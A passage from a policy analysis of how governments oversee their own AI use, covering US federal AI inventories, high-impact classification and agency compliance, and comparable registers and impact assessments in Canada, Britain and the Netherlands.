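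Agencies seem to have made little use of waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agencies' compliance plans and found none that reported granting one. One reason may be that classifying a system as not high-impact is easier. A waiver needs the chief AI officer's personal decision and an annual renewal, and may exempt the system from only one required practice. An official other than the chief AI officer can make the classification, which exempts the system from all seven.

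### A tax model's route through the IRS

The IRS policy took effect in February 2026 and shows how an agency can divide up this work. Suppose a team there wants a model that scores tax returns, so that examiners can audit the returns with the highest scores. IRS staff would take it through roughly these steps:

1. A manager known as the accountable agency official approves the project, and the team enters it in the IRS inventory. This official answers for the results of the work that the model will support.
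2. The official decides whether the model is high-impact. The IRS added AI that "informs or influences" the selection of taxpayers for audit to OMB's list, so the presumption is that it is. If the official disagrees, she must record her reasons. A group of specialists called the AI Assurance Team then reviews them, and a senior data board makes the final decision.
3. The team carries out the seven practices and writes the impact assessment. It also completes a separate privacy and civil liberties assessment, because the model uses personal information.
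4. The AI Assurance Team acts as independent reviewer and records its findings in the inventory.
5. The accountable official accepts the remaining risk, and examiners can start using the model.
6. The team monitors the model and checks its inventory entries at least once a year. If the model performs badly, the official must plan to discontinue it until the team has fixed it. If nobody can reduce the risk adequately, the IRS must stop using it.

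A waiver request would go through the AI Assurance Team and the data board to the chief AI officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, and nobody inside the IRS can approve one.

The IRS is stricter than OMB requires in some respects. Its "informs or influences" test is much wider than OMB's "principal basis", although the official's final decision still uses OMB's definition. The second review of that decision is also useful, but it covers only uses that the official has already recognised as being on the presumed list. The policy does not appear to require anyone to check her judgement that a use was never on the list.

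The record-keeping rules make it harder to find out later whether these steps helped. The IRS keeps the documentation of an AI use for the life of the system plus three years, but keeps test logs only until newer ones replace them. An evaluator who wants to compare a model's errors before and after a change might find only whatever summary the team put in the impact assessment.

### Hiring software and the "principal basis" test

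An agency's obligations depend mostly on whether a system is classified as high-impact. If the tax model is high-impact, the IRS must complete seven practices or obtain a waiver. Otherwise, OMB's rules require little beyond an inventory entry. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some common commercial products on a form instead of listing them in the inventory, but agencies must report every high-impact use individually.

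Hiring is the clearest recent example of how much depends on this judgement. On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, sent agencies a memorandum titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It lists four uses that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related materials, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analysing completed hiring in aggregate. Supporting the evaluation of applicants can include screening résumés.

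OPM wanted agencies to move faster. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, while the government took an average of 87 days to hire someone. His example was AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé. In his view, the job requirements and the résumé still determine the result, as long as the official considers the whole application.

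OPM's memorandum makes the same argument more carefully. OPM accepts, as OMB had already said, that human oversight does not by itself exempt a system. The exemption depends on whether the justification for the decision comes from the AI or from the official's own judgement. The AI is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official reads the underlying documents, evaluates them against the requirements and would have reached the same result without it. If the official merely approves what the software produced, the AI is a principal basis and the agency must apply the minimum practices. OPM applies this reasoning even to software that scores and ranks candidates, as long as the official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

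Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that software could summarise and recommend candidates, strongly influencing who gets the job, and still escape the safeguards (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution had already called the underlying "principal basis" test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision at all. By then, agencies had listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had judged not to be, many of them because of that test.

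OPM's reading seems faithful to M-25-21, which says that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. In practice, though, the exemption depends on work that agencies buy the software to avoid. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and an official needs 12 minutes to read each application, or 200 hours. If she relies on AI summaries and spends two minutes on each, she needs only 33 hours, but the use is high-impact because she has not independently reviewed the applications. If the AI helps her find the relevant passages and she still reads everything, in nine minutes each, the use can stay exempt and she saves 50 hours. An agency therefore has a reason to write in its paperwork that officials read every application, even as its staff come to rely on the summaries.

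OPM partly anticipated this. It tells agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening by sampling, especially for rejected applicants. An agency that uses OPM's model paperwork also commits to reconsidering the classification if audits show that the human review is not working as documented. Those checks could catch an official who spends two minutes on each file. But the agency runs them itself, and once it classifies the software as not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires it to test the software before use or have an independent reviewer examine it.

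## What public records show about US agencies' compliance

Agencies must publish their inventories, so outsiders can check some of what OMB requires. Researchers, auditors and reporters have done this since 2022. Their counts mostly cover outputs, such as published lists and completed impact assessments.

### The starting point in 2022 and 2023

Agencies' early compliance was poor. In October and November 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public sources for evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act. They could verify fewer than 40% (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023). About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for their AI regulation had not done so. Roughly half of agencies had published no inventory of their AI uses, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

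Some agencies may have done the work without announcing it, since the search covered only public material. That would not explain a missing inventory, because agencies had to publish their inventories. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and to vague instructions.

GAO had better access because it could interview officials. In December 2023 it reported that 10 of 23 large civilian agencies had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Its findings also supported the complaint about vague instructions: the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to meet certain requirements. Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 AI uses, but only about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 inventories were complete, and the other 15 had missing or inaccurate information.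 Two inventories included software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

The requirements GAO checked included preparing an inventory, planning how to update it, and planning for the agency's powers to regulate AI, so even the ten compliant agencies had not necessarily tested any system.

Agencies' compliance had improved by the time Stanford HAI published *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a follow-up to the 2022 search. Fifty-five had published plans for complying with OMB's 2024 memorandum, and 94% of the largest agencies had named a chief AI officer. Most of these officers (89%) already had another senior job, such as chief information officer.

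### Following the same systems across three releases

Each of these studies describes a single moment, so none can show what happened to a particular system as the rules changed. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) links entries across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. It is the closest thing yet to a longitudinal study of the federal rules, although it follows what agencies wrote about their systems, not the systems themselves.

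The linking was difficult because OMB gave the entries no stable identifiers. The 2024 file had no identifier column at all, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and agencies often renamed their systems. Das and colleagues compared entries only within the same agency, in roughly these steps:

1. They standardised the titles by removing capitals, punctuation and the term "AI".
2. They accepted pairs with identical titles, using the name of the bureau to separate duplicates. They also accepted a pair if one title began with the other and the shorter one had at least 40 characters.
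3. They gave each remaining pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. The title counted for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the bureau for 8%.
4. An algorithm chose the best set of one-to-one pairs from these scores.
5. Das read the pairs that scored above a threshold and accepted or rejected each one.

The fifth step was necessary because the scores alone could not separate good matches from bad ones. Das accepted the match between "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" in 2024 and "Taxpayer 90" in 2025, although it scored only 0.51 because the descriptions had no similarity. Das rejected the match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

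The procedure linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, and 150 across all three years. About 87% of the 2024–2025 links came from the title rules, so mistakes in Das's review could affect only a small part of the results. Missing links are a bigger concern, because about 800 of the 2,133 entries in the 2024 release were not linked to a 2025 entry. Agencies will have dropped some of these systems and renamed or merged others. Entries that agencies rewrote heavily are the hardest to link, so the study probably understates how much the record changed.

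### More entries and fewer blanks

The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. The growth reflects both better reporting and new AI, and the files don't show how much comes from each. The 2025 total also leaves out many of the common commercial products that agencies report separately. In that separate file, 37 of 45 agencies list Microsoft Copilot, with no information about the data it handles or who checks its output.

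Agencies also left fewer required answers blank. Blanks fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025 on the question of who developed a system, and from 57.6% to 34.5% on the question of which demographic variables a model uses. But the answers did not become more informative. Agencies named actual demographic variables in 65 entries in 2024 and in only 36 in 2025, when the inventory was much larger. Many of the other answers were general assurances of compliance with the law, which the study's software counted as answers because it did not assess their content.

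In 2025, OMB also dropped three questions it had asked in 2024. One was whether documentation of a system's performance and intended use was available for review, and agencies had reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries. The others were whether high-risk systems could act without direct human involvement, and what agencies had done about differences in performance between demographic groups. OMB added a question on whether operators had received training.

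Das and colleagues could compare answers about impact assessments for only 26 of the 1,332 linked uses, because of these changes and because the safeguard questions apply only to some systems. Agencies answered in both years for 17 of the 26, but for the other nine they answered in 2024 and left the question blank in 2025. The study therefore shows well how agencies fill in the inventory, but it provides little evidence about whether their safeguards improved.

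Where comparison was possible, most of the changes came from two departments. Across four questions that OMB asked about the same systems in both years, the Department of Justice supplied 89% of the new answers, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. Justice filled in whole columns that it had left empty in 2024. Veterans Affairs had described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in 2024, including patients' race, sex, age and socioeconomic status, but left the same questions blank a year later, with no sign in the record that the model had changed.

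At a third department, a large change in answers may not reflect a change in practice. In 2024 the Department of the Interior reported that 75.4% of its linked uses had an authority to operate, the security approval that federal information systems need. In 2025 it answered "no" for 88.4% of them. It seems more likely that someone there interpreted the question differently than that the department lost or withdrew dozens of approvals.

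Agencies reported especially little about training the people who use these systems. In 2025, they had established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, mostly at Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. Justice reported training in progress for all of its uses, and Veterans Affairs left every answer blank. The study's percentages imply that about 41 of about 227 deployed high-impact uses had established training. Excluding the 94 uses at Veterans Affairs would raise the share to about 31%, which is still low for a practice that OMB first required in March 2024.

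### Systems that left the high-impact category

Changes of category may be the most important changes in the inventory, because so many obligations depend on how a use is classified. Das and colleagues linked 272 uses that agencies had called rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 to entries in the 2025 inventory. Agencies classified 228 of them as high-impact in 2025. They did not classify the other 44, about one in six, as high-impact, so they no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those uses.

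Agencies classified the 44 systems as not high-impact in two ways. They placed 16 in the category for systems that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has judged not to be, which requires a written justification. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them, including all those at Veterans Affairs. Systems that agencies had labelled only rights-impacting were much more likely to be among the 44 (24 of 102) than systems they had labelled both rights- and safety-impacting (14 of 153).

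The written justifications are not very informative either. Across the 2025 inventory, agencies justified 109 decisions that a presumed high-impact use was not high-impact, but they used only 69 different texts. All 32 justifications from Justice were the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition and denies that the system meets it. One concerned LexisNexis Accurint, which Justice had called rights-impacting in 2024. Justice described the system's outputs in identical words in both years. For several projects, the Department of Energy wrote "In development stage and impact has not been determined", which is a reason to postpone a decision, not to decide that a system is low-risk.

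Similar systems also ended up in different categories. PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Veterans Affairs classified one model in GE's Vivid line as high-impact but not another, though it reported the same output for both. Both classifications of PATTERN could be right, because the category depends on how an office uses a system, but the public has no way to check.

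### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

The files that Das and colleagues used date from April 2026, and some agencies were still updating their own inventories. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies after the April 3 deadline and compared their replies with whatever they had published. The responses varied a great deal:

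| Agency | Response to the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. Retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails and that it had removed non-compliant uses. |
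| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot. Gave no information about appeals for its other two. |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact. |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact. Had not finished the practices for its one deployed high-impact use. |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no update and did not reply. |

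NASA's reply did not match its own inventory, which listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. A survey based only on agencies' statements would have counted NASA as compliant.

Veterans Affairs changed its records the most, going from blank answers to complete ones within a few months. If it answered "yes" on operator training for all 90 uses, the government-wide share of uses with established training would rise from 18% to about 59%. Some of that rise might come from new training, but the department might equally have trained its staff years earlier and only now recorded it. The inventory would look the same in both cases.

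Waivers remained rare. The Department of Energy reported one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool did not need a waiver, because the department had classified it as not high-impact. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that agencies might use more waivers in future and that these would help show how the rules were working.

### Homeland Security and Mobile Fortify

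Homeland Security was the most important of the late departments because it uses AI to decide whom to stop, question and investigate. Its January 2026 inventory had 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that the department presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Those 46 and the 32 at Justice make up roughly seven in ten such judgements in the federal inventory.

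One of the 51 high-impact uses was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents use to photograph a person's face and compare it with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it in May 2025. In January 2026, ICE reported that it was still working on the impact assessment and monitoring protocols and had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. The app had no fail-safe and no appeals process for people it misidentified. Operator training was also unfinished, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Agents had by then been using the app for about eight months without most of the safeguards, though ICE had not yet missed OMB's deadline.

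The deadline passed, and the department published no update until the summer. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) quotes the new answer on monitoring, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", and notes that ICE gave no monitoring results and no figure for the app's performance. ICE also reported that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection. The app was still in use, and the inventory does not show whether ICE finished the work before the deadline and reported it late or kept using a non-compliant system for weeks or months.

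EconoTimes also reported that GAO checked the department's January inventory in February and found that it contained the required information. The inventory could pass this check even though the safeguards for Mobile Fortify were unfinished, because an answer of "in progress" counts as information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) were more critical, arguing in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

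The summer update changed much more than the entry for Mobile Fortify. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The department had generally filled in the safeguard fields, but it had also made these changes:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact, gave no justification, and erased the safeguard answers it had already published.
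- ICE moved a licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to a pilot. It removed the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress".
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. In January it had listed the same tool as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked appeals as not applicable.
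- The department retired four uses, three of them high-impact.

FedScoop reported at the time that OMB had given the department five short extensions under the 2024 rules. In 2026 the department could not get an extension and reported late. OMB does not appear to have penalised it publicly.

The department has since given itself more discretion. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so it should not override OMB's minimum practices. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the directive does not require waivers to have an end date or be disclosed to Congress or the public.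 People who rely on published records may therefore never learn that a waiver was granted.

### Systems that never reached the inventory

These counts exclude any AI use that agencies don't report. The Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026, more than five years after the first order to compile one. It had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. According to a GAO report described in FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, the agency also had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 each of the 21 had been decommissioned or paused, or had never been deployed.

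The agency has since stopped using the fraud tool, so the tool probably never appeared in a public inventory while it was scoring loans. The agency was also among those that reported no high-impact uses at the April deadline. That may be accurate now, but the public record could not have shown whether the agency had any in 2021. GAO recommended that the agency specify who is responsible for reporting its AI, and the agency agreed.

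Larger agencies' public AI inventories have gaps too. Records released in a lawsuit show that ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024 and that 23 were in the public inventory, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the department had kept 66 uses on its internal list out of public reporting without formal justification, EconoTimes reported. Agencies can legally withhold sensitive uses, and an annual list is always somewhat out of date. But if 19 of ICE's 42 tools were missing, a compliance rate calculated from the public entries could be far from the true rate. The missing tools may well be the more sensitive ones, in which case the public entries would make compliance look better than it is.

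### Whether withdrawals and reclassifications show that the rules work

A working rule should lead agencies to withdraw some uses of AI. Such withdrawals would also be the best evidence in these records that the framework affects decisions, because a manager who stops using a system has done more than complete a form. Labor's statement fits this reading, since the department tied its withdrawals directly to the federal standards. The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew around the deadline also fit.

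However, agencies retire a lot of software anyway. Das and colleagues found that, by the 2025 release, agencies had retired 80 (14%) of the 584 linked uses that were in operation in 2024. Veterans Affairs pulled back 4 of 94 (about 4%) at the April deadline. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first also includes low-risk systems and covers about a year, during which an earlier compliance deadline passed. But they suggest that a few retirements in the spring of 2026 would have been unremarkable without any rule.

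ICE's withdrawal of its Hurricane Score is the hardest to interpret. ICE had used the score since 2019 to rate people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, and a wrong score could lead to stricter supervision. In 2024 ICE reported that people could contest the result, and listed false positives and bias among the risks. In 2025 it reported that the law did not allow appeals, and no longer mentioned bias. It then retired the score, apparently without a public explanation. ICE may have concluded that the score could not meet OMB's requirements, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped the agency as intended (FedScoop).

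Reclassification is also ambiguous. OMB narrowed the definition of the top category in 2025, so officials who applied it honestly would have moved some systems out. Some of the earlier labels were also probably too cautious. The two uses that Energy reclassified were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and office assistants are rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. Agencies also raised 13 linked uses to high-impact that they had labeled neither rights- nor safety-impacting in 2024.

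Other cases look more like avoidance. Customs and Border Protection had already published its safeguard answers for the travellers' identity tool, so removing them saved no work and left the public with less information. ICE's licence plate tool had been operating for months when the agency relabelled it a pilot, and pilots are exempt from the full practices. The Justice Department's 32 identical sentences suggest that nobody wrote down an assessment of each system, though they do not prove that its decisions were wrong.

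The deadline seems to have worked well for getting agencies to fill in forms, and it may have led them to remove a few systems. The evidence that it improved safeguards is weaker, because an agency could comply by changing a system's label, which was often the part of the record it explained least. OMB could make it easier to distinguish better safeguards from changed labels by adopting a recommendation from Das and colleagues. Whenever an agency moves a system into or out of the high-impact category, it would have to state what evidence it considered and whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed.

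Even with better explanations, the records would not show how these systems affect people. Agencies write the records about themselves, and none of the 36 fields in the 2025 inventory covers how often a system is wrong. An agency can truthfully report that it has tested and monitored a face-matching app without revealing how many people the app has misidentified. The inventory also doesn't show whether the people Hurricane Score used to rate are better off now that ICE officers decide without it how strictly to supervise them.

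## Registers and impact assessments in Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia

Agencies in other countries also describe their own AI, but in quite different forms. Canadian officials fill in a questionnaire that gives each system a score. British departments publish a detailed record of each tool. The Netherlands has a public register, and its national auditor examines some of the systems themselves. Australia started with a single statement from each agency.

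### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, more than a year before the first US order that required inventories. The secretariat sets management rules for the Canadian government. The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa.

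The directive is wider than the US high-impact category because it also covers software that follows only rules people wrote and software that merely assists an official's judgement. The invented benefits agency could not avoid the directive by arguing that caseworkers' findings, not the fraud score, are the principal basis for stopping a payment.

In other ways the directive is narrow. It applies only to systems in production that a department developed or bought after April 1, 2020. Some federal AI systems date back to 1994, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), so a few older ones may never have needed an assessment. Early versions also covered only decisions about members of the public. A draft internal review criticised the rules as too narrow, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too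 narrow and risk damaging public trust*, and the secretariat later extended them to the government's internal services (its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*).

### How answers become a score

Officials find out what they must do for a particular system by filling in an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, and each answer adds points:

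| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, who the clients are) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether it can explain its results, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (what the system helps to decide) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (on rights, health, income and so on, and how reversible it is) | 20 | 52 |
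| Data (personal information, security, accuracy) | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, with a maximum of 77 points. Most of these points are for measures such as audit trails, privacy protection and a process for challenging decisions, and 10 are for consulting people. The tool then works out the level as follows:

1. It adds up the risk points to give a raw impact score.
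2. It adds up the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. It converts the result into a percentage of the maximum risk score. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

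Suppose the benefits agency's fraud software gets 93 risk points, or 55% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points, it gets no deduction and is at Level III. With 62, its score falls to 79, or 47%, and it is at Level II.

That single point matters because the level determines most of the safeguards. These were some of the main differences in the April 2023 version of the directive, which the secretariat has since amended:

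| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation | Notice, plus published documentation |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and a course | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff complete them |
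| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

At Level III, a caseworker would have to make the final decision on each claim, and the head of the department would have to approve the system. At Level II, the directive would let the agency stop payments automatically, and the system would not need the department head's approval. The agency could move from Level III to Level II by doing one more consultation.

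The deduction seems too generous, because officials earn it by reporting what they have done or plan to do, and a written recourse process scores the same whether or not anyone manages to use it. There is still some logic to a deduction, since a well-managed system presumably needs less supervision. Any cut-off also produces odd results for systems close to it.

The rule for missing information is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. That is cautious for the mitigation questions, where a low score means no credit, but for the risk questions it can understate the risk. If the agency did not know the answers to data questions worth 10 of its 93 points, its score would fall to 83, or 49%, and the software would drop to Level II.

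The secretariat has partly guarded against this by requiring departments to do the assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and before the system enters production, when they should know more. They must publish the second version and review it both on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The secretariat also advises departments to have a mixed team complete the questionnaire. Officials interviewed for the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* said that IT departments did many of the early assessments, and that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may not be equipped to do them alone.

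At every level, departments must have processes to test a system for unintended bias before launch and to monitor its results afterwards. They must also tell clients how to challenge a decision, and they must keep the right to examine and test software they license from a vendor. But as in the United States, no level limits how often a system may be wrong. The score is mainly an estimate of how much damage a system could do, so a Level II system is not necessarily more accurate than a Level III one.

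### How many assessments Canada has published

Departments were slow to publish assessments. The Globe and Mail found only one in an early count, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, and the Treasury Board itself had submitted it. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had failed to do one. By 2021 the total was two, according to The Logic. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported 18 in April 2024, and Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reported 22 by August. That is about four a year since the directive took effect. Departments have since added more. In August 2025, the immigration department released an assessment, listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government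 Portal*, of the facial recognition it uses for passports.

Many of the hundreds of AI projects that researchers had found did not involve decisions about anyone, and others were experiments or predated April 2020, so comparing that total with these 22 assessments would overstate how many are missing. Nobody seems to have published a list of the systems that need an assessment, so no outsider can calculate a compliance rate. Twenty-two is still surprisingly low for a government that makes millions of decisions a year about taxes, benefits and borders.

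Nearly half of the published assessments come from one department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). It may use more automation than other departments, or it may be more diligent. IRCC told a parliamentary committee in December 2023 that it had published more assessments than any other department and had received a perfect score for compliance in the secretariat's review of how departments are managed (IRCC's *CIMM* (2023)). The separate Immigration and Refugee Board had done no assessments, but it also reported buying no AI services, so it may not have needed any. A simple count would not distinguish this from National Defence's missing assessment.

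In immigration, the directive does seem to have made more information public. A 2015 law let the immigration department automate decisions if the minister made the system available to officers. *Revisiting ‘who gets in’*, a study of Canadian border and migration automation, describes transparency from 2015 through 2021 as optional, and its authors had to rely partly on access-to-information requests. The department's assessments are now online.

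Assessments are also hard to compare over time. According to Kaye, the secretariat has repeatedly changed the criteria and scoring since 2019, so a system that scored 55% in one year might score differently in another.

### Canada's AI register

In November 2025, the government added a register that covers many more systems than the assessments do, but in less detail. It lists AI that federal institutions are exploring, developing or using, including research projects, but excludes AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. The secretariat called the register an early version. According to the OECD, staff assembled it from existing government material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests.

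*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal institutions. About 39% of the systems, or roughly 160, were in production, and another 44% were in development. Departments had built 43% of the systems themselves and bought 38% from vendors. Microsoft supplied 46 systems.

Government staff were the main users of 86% of the systems. Much of the register covers office work, but a tool that only staff use can still matter a great deal to the public. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

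The researchers then examined what departments had written in the descriptions about data, uncertainty, training and human judgement. About a quarter of the entries did not specify the system's data. Many did not mention that the system could make mistakes, even when it classified documents or summarised cases. One tool uses computer vision to check identity documents for people who need a social insurance number. Its entry refers to what happens "when certain criteria are met", but does not explain how the tool handles poor images or new kinds of fraud. Entries rarely described how staff learn to interpret a system's output or when they should overrule it.

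Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable tooling and leaves out the human decisions around it. The evidence supports this criticism of the register but is much weaker as evidence about the systems, because a department may train its staff well and have had no reason to mention it in the documents that went into the register. The main fields the study lists include capabilities, data sources and vendors, and none covers training or appeals. OMB did ask US agencies about operator training, so outsiders could see how rarely agencies reported it.

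The government may fix some of this. It held a public consultation on the next version from January to March 2026 and promised to report on the responses in the autumn (the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*). Adding a field that states whether each system falls under the directive and links to its assessment would let anyone count the missing assessments.

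### Britain's transparency records

Britain's main instrument is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that the government first published in November 2021. A department fills in one record for each tool. The first part of the record is a short description for the public. The second has much more detail, including who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into decision-making, what data it uses, how people oversee it, and what risks the department has identified.

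The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly, such as chatbots. "Significantly influence" is a looser test than the US "principal basis", so software that ranks benefit claims for investigation should clearly need a record. But the British register is for public disclosure, and publishing a record does not require anyone to approve the tool. A comparison of Chinese and British registers, cited in the US study by Das and colleagues, found that registers can serve purposes ranging from disclosure to approval before a product reaches the market.

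The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the change, and the public collection had only nine records. Departments then published a batch in December, and the total reached 33 in January 2025.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised this progress in its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*, warning that slow work on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The committee had good reason to think that records were missing. In a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, 37% of 87 government bodies said they were already using AI, typically for one or two purposes each. Some of those uses would not have needed a record, but it is hard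 to believe that nearly all were exempt.

The collection grew by only a few records in its first three years, including nine months in which the standard was mandatory, and then more than tripled in about two months, when newspapers and MPs were paying attention. Departments can't have written all of those records from scratch in a few weeks, so they were probably already preparing some of them. Still, the episode suggests that an obligation without a published deadline or a penalty achieves little until somebody outside government starts checking how many records departments have published.

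### The Dutch register and the Court of Audit

The Netherlands had an unusually strong reason to act. Its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk model that used nationality, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Amsterdam had launched a city register in 2020, one of the first in the world. (Amsterdam later tested a welfare fraud model, with results that belong with other measured deployments.)

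Government organisations write their own entries in the national register, and no general law has required them to take part. Studies reviewed by Das and colleagues found that Dutch organisations disclosed information selectively and that their practices for managing registers were immature and varied widely.

The Netherlands stands out for its Court of Audit, an independent body that checks government spending and policy. The Court had developed requirements for algorithms covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security. In 2022 it applied them to nine algorithms used by government organisations, some simple and some more complex. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for instance, were not checking for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. Other problems included weak control over who could access a system and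 poor agreements with outside suppliers.

Nine algorithms are too few to estimate how common these failings were, and the court did not choose them at random. But the audit is better evidence than a register entry because the auditors checked for themselves. An organisation can claim in a register that it monitors for bias, but that claim is harder to maintain when an auditor asks to see the results.

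In 2024 the Court of Audit ran a broader but less detailed survey. Seventy central government organisations reported 433 AI systems, including experiments and systems they had stopped using. Only 5% of these, about 22 systems, were in the public register. Experiments have less need of a public entry than systems in daily use, but the register still gave a very incomplete picture of Dutch government AI. Organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. All these figures are self-reported, so the true position could be worse.

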